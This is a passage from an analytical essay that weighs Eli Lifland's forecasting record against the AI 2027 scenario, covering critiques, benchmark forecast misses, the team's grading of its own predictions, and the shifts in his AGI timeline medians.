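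Lifland read the critique before publication, and he and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes it identified. He agreed that a graph the team had posted on social media did not represent a typical run of the model. He also dropped one argument for the superexponential curve because titotal had shown that, if anything, it counted against the curve. In his updated model, the median dates for superhuman coders had moved to 2029 and 2030, but the chance of their arriving by the end of 2027 was still about 25% to 40%. He at first thought the criticisms would not shift his overall median much, then added that they plausibly would. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside response, welcomed the substance of titotal's work but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

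Lifland and titotal have a deeper disagreement about the role of judgment. Lifland thinks forecasters should adjust models by intuition and include factors that nobody has measured, because leaving them out is also a guess. titotal wants either a strong theoretical reason or a good match with data before anyone bases decisions on a model. I don't think a forecasting record can settle this, but it is relevant. Samotsvety's wins came from its final probabilities, and someone can get good probabilities from a crude model if they know how far to trust it. Lifland did discount his original model. Its median for superhuman coders was 2028, while his overall forecast was 2030.

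The more a model depends on intuition, the more its forecast depends on the person making it, and the less independent support the model provides. In December 2025, Lifland and his co-authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". INFER tested Lifland's intuition on trade figures and Chinese politics, where he found out within months if he was wrong. His errors on COVID are a closer parallel to the AI forecasts, since they came from trusting a simple model.

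Few critics dispute Lifland's record itself. titotal complained that AI 2027 came across as rigorous work by "forecasting experts". When one of its authors joked that it was peak AI forecasting, titotal replied that in that case "perhaps forecasting should not be taken very seriously". titotal was questioning what forecasting can do and did not dispute Lifland's competition results. The clearest warnings about extending the record to AI forecasts come from Samotsvety.

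### When good forecasters disagree

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, used the same method as Lifland but expected superhuman coders later. Its median was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic, according to Schwarz in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. To reach this milestone, a company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI coders as it had human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

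The two sides roughly agreed on how soon AI would master RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks that take a skilled human about eight hours, but they disagreed about everything that had to happen afterwards.

| Remaining step | FutureSearch | Lifland and Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Handling large, complex codebases | 11 months | 3 months |
| Working without quick feedback | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
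| Reaching the required cost and speed | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Other gaps between the benchmark and real work | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Total | 57.5 months | 18.3 months |

On feedback, for example, FutureSearch reasoned that if a task takes a human six months, developers can't easily train AI on it in much less than six months, because somebody has to produce or check the training examples.

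FutureSearch's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025) sums up the difference as superhuman coders taking "about 3x longer". That matches the totals in the table and is close to right for Jurkovic's overall forecast, but it exaggerates the disagreement with Lifland. Counting from April 2025, FutureSearch expected a wait of more than eight years and Lifland expected around five. Both gave 80% ranges that ran from 2026 or 2027 to beyond 2050, so neither would be very surprised if the other turned out to be right.

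The split inside Samotsvety is wider. Nuño Sempere, who was just behind Lifland on INFER's all-time leaderboard, put the chance of doom from AI at around 10%. In 2022 Lifland put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 35%. They weren't answering identical questions, but their INFER scores don't show whose estimate is better.

Sempere's reasons are mostly about how people come to believe in AI risk. Someone who finds the argument silly will usually move on, while someone who finds it convincing may spend years improving it, so the published arguments will look one-sided whether or not the conclusion is true. He said other members of Samotsvety had counterarguments, but he still thought the point was strong. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning about concepts that may not fit the AI systems people eventually build, and doubted that anyone could forecast such things accurately decades ahead.

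Relying on a group's combined forecast instead of any one member's works best when members make different mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But Samotsvety's members had mostly read the same report on AI risk and discussed it section by section in weekly meetings, so if it misled them, it probably misled many of them in the same direction.

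## How Lifland and his colleagues have done on questions about AI

Lifland did much worse in his early AI contests than on INFER. In 2022 he finished 70th of 146 in an AI benchmark tournament on the forecasting site Hypermind. He came 15th in Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which he considered a poor result given the number of people answering each question. He thought that tournament mostly tested how well people turned past trends into probability distributions. In at least one round he extrapolated counts of new research papers without allowing for seasonal swings.

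### The benchmark misses of 2022

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind of how AI would score on several benchmarks by June 2022. The best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, was then about 7%. The crowd's median forecast was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, the crowd expected 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. Lifland also badly underestimated both scores, but he finished slightly above the middle of the field because nearly everyone else did the same.

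He gave two main reasons. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew so many people to work on language models. He had also paid too little attention to how fast AI usually improves on a new language benchmark. Models had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, an earlier benchmark, in about a year and a half.

Lifland then revised his other forecasts. He moved his median for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI reached gold level in July 2025, so even the revised median was eight years late. He also moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050, and raised his probability that it would arrive by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%.

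A reader argued that Lifland should have gone further, because forecasters had been wrong several times in the same direction. Lifland replied that a few questions shouldn't count for too much, and cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus that found weak evidence of the opposite bias. The reader turned out to be right about the direction. Lifland's caution was reasonable given the evidence he had, but he admitted he had no good way to turn a surprising benchmark score into a new date for advanced AI. He called his method "very brittle" and set out to build a better model of AI progress.

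### The survey on 2025

The next public test was a survey by AI Digest, which asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. The median forecast was close to the outcome on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
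| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the miss. The more optimistic forecasters might have tripled the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, which would still have given only $19.2 billion.

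Several of Lifland's colleagues did well. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo had a harder task because he answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open. He came eighth among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. These ranks cover only the staff who agreed to be named, so the team as a whole may have done worse than they suggest.

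Lifland's own rank isn't public. He chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. That was a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest, but it means readers can't use the best recent test of short-run AI forecasting to judge his own accuracy.

His colleagues gained most on Cybench, where AI improved faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than the crowd expected. They lost most by overestimating AI progress on benchmarks close to the core of AI 2027. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench.

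Half of the people in the survey expected human-level AI by 2030. The AI Futures Project suggested that, taken naively, their accuracy in forecasting benchmark results meant that AI was on track for that date. But the forecasters who expected it after 2030 were slightly more accurate, although the difference could easily be chance. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that advanced AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between him and Lifland is how far each trusts benchmarks as a measure of progress towards advanced AI.

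### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before, the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the coming years one at a time. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". But Alexander was by then a co-author of AI 2027, and people remember the essay partly because it turned out well. Still, the essay forecast AI itself several years ahead, and nothing in Lifland's INFER record does that.

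AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to score it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each metric a "pace of progress" multiplier. A metric that took 12 months to make the gains the scenario predicted in six has a pace of 0.5. They then averaged the multipliers within categories such as compute, and combined the category averages.

In February 2026 this method gave a pace of about 65%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the 65% figure, even though it made their scenario look worse, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought less informative than what AI could do with it.

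To turn a pace into a date, divide the time the scenario allows by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (months in the scenario ÷ pace)

In AI 2027, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
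| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

A pace of 65% therefore delays automated coding by less than a year. Averaging the same predictions differently gives 84% instead, which changes the date by seven months. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After allowing for that, they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

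The average also hid large differences. The team estimated in February that revenue was at 80% of what the scenario had predicted, but that AI's speed-up of AI research was at only 17%. That speed-up drives all the events in the scenario's 2027, so falling behind on it was more serious than falling behind on a benchmark.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it averaged them, with 75% as its main figure. Part of the increase may come from changes in method. The team had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and had started estimating AI's effect on research separately for public models and for models that companies use internally. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, which made the later figures look further behind.

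The written story had mixed results. The team thought its "Coding Automation" section, on early 2026, was very accurate. The story was also about right that the best Chinese models would be around six months behind. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the story predicted, and security at the leading American companies was probably worse than predicted.

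By August, the team's largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which it had measured by how many Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed to be a much bigger topic than a year earlier. A reader objected that the survey was more trustworthy than the impressions of people who work on AI, and one team member agreed that outsiders should see it that way. People who grade their own forecasts are tempted to question the measures on which they did badly, but the team kept this result in its grading.

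There have been few outside checks. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September, and that events were running about a month behind the scenario. A one-month delay in the first six months is a pace of roughly 83%, faster than Lifland and his colleagues estimated in February. But the assessment noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

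### How other forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

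The gap was widest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

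Todd rated AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, but he used the team's own figure of 70% to 90% for the scenario's overall pace, so his rating is not a separate test of that pace. His comparison on revenue is more independent. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, even though critics had called the scenario wildly aggressive. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

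When almost everyone expects too little progress, the people who expected the most will look best, whether or not they reasoned well. AI 2027 would have looked bad if progress had stalled in 2025, and one fast period can't show whether its forecasters had good judgment or just always expect fast progress. The scenario's errors were fairly small, though, which is better evidence in its favour than having expected fast progress. It was somewhat too fast on most metrics, while many of the forecasts Todd examined were years too slow.

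### Lifland's changing timelines

Lifland's own forecast dates have moved a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median dates up to January 2026, and the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds those for April. The first two dates in the table are for transformative AI. The rest are for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which the team also calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

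| Date of forecast | AGI median | What changed his mind |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | – |
| July 2022 | 2050 | MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the AI 2027 model; RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished AI 2027 model |
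| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence of AI slowing programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | – |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland changed his median date for AGI five times, always to an earlier date. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way they will move next. If anything, their medians should drift later as the years pass without AGI. This pattern suggests that Lifland reacted too little each time, though five changes aren't many. In 2021, when his median was 2060, Kokotajlo's was 2029. Lifland later cited Kokotajlo's work as one reason for moving to 2050.

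His dates for automated coding need more care because the milestone changed. In April 2025 his median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. In January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, was early 2032. The Automated Coder is a somewhat easier milestone, so his timeline had lengthened by more than the two years between the dates. The new model behind the change, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

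Several newspapers wrongly reported this as the team postponing a confident prediction of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year when they published *AI 2027* (2025), but their medians were later. The newspapers were comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The medians had also moved later, though, Lifland's by four years.

In April 2026 Lifland moved his forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2030. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was growing faster than he had assumed, so he cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5.

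The AXRP interview can mislead on this point because it appeared in August 2026, but Lifland recorded it before the April update. In it, he gave medians of 2032 for the Automated Coder, 2035 for AGI and about 2036 for superintelligence. He gave a 20% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by about the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it would take until the late 2030s or longer.

By the real August update, the team's timelines had become slightly shorter and it had a new way to estimate them. It took the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x at the Automated Coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19:

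5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

That gives about May 2028. Methods based on company revenue and on METR's task lengths gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The August forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The team had not agreed on that assumption for its earlier forecasts, so those dates aren't strictly comparable.

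Lifland still put his own date later than the model's, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same in April 2025, and in August he thought his April date looked more accurate than the model's.

Within three months he had changed his mind. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028. An AI that could replace a company's researchers could almost certainly replace its programmers too, so if they are right, the 2025 model's forecast was closer than Lifland's adjusted one, but still too late.

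The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x, which would put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

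That is a bad miss for a model the team had just described as much better tested than its predecessor. It is also a reversal, because in February AI's effect on research was the measure on which the scenario had been furthest behind. Either AI began to help researchers much more within nine months, or nobody can yet measure the effect well, and probably both. As a check, the team tried several simpler methods, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Extrapolating from staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

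Much depends on whether METR's estimate is right, and METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If the total were 1.3x, AI's share would be smaller still, and there would be much less speed-up for the August model to explain.
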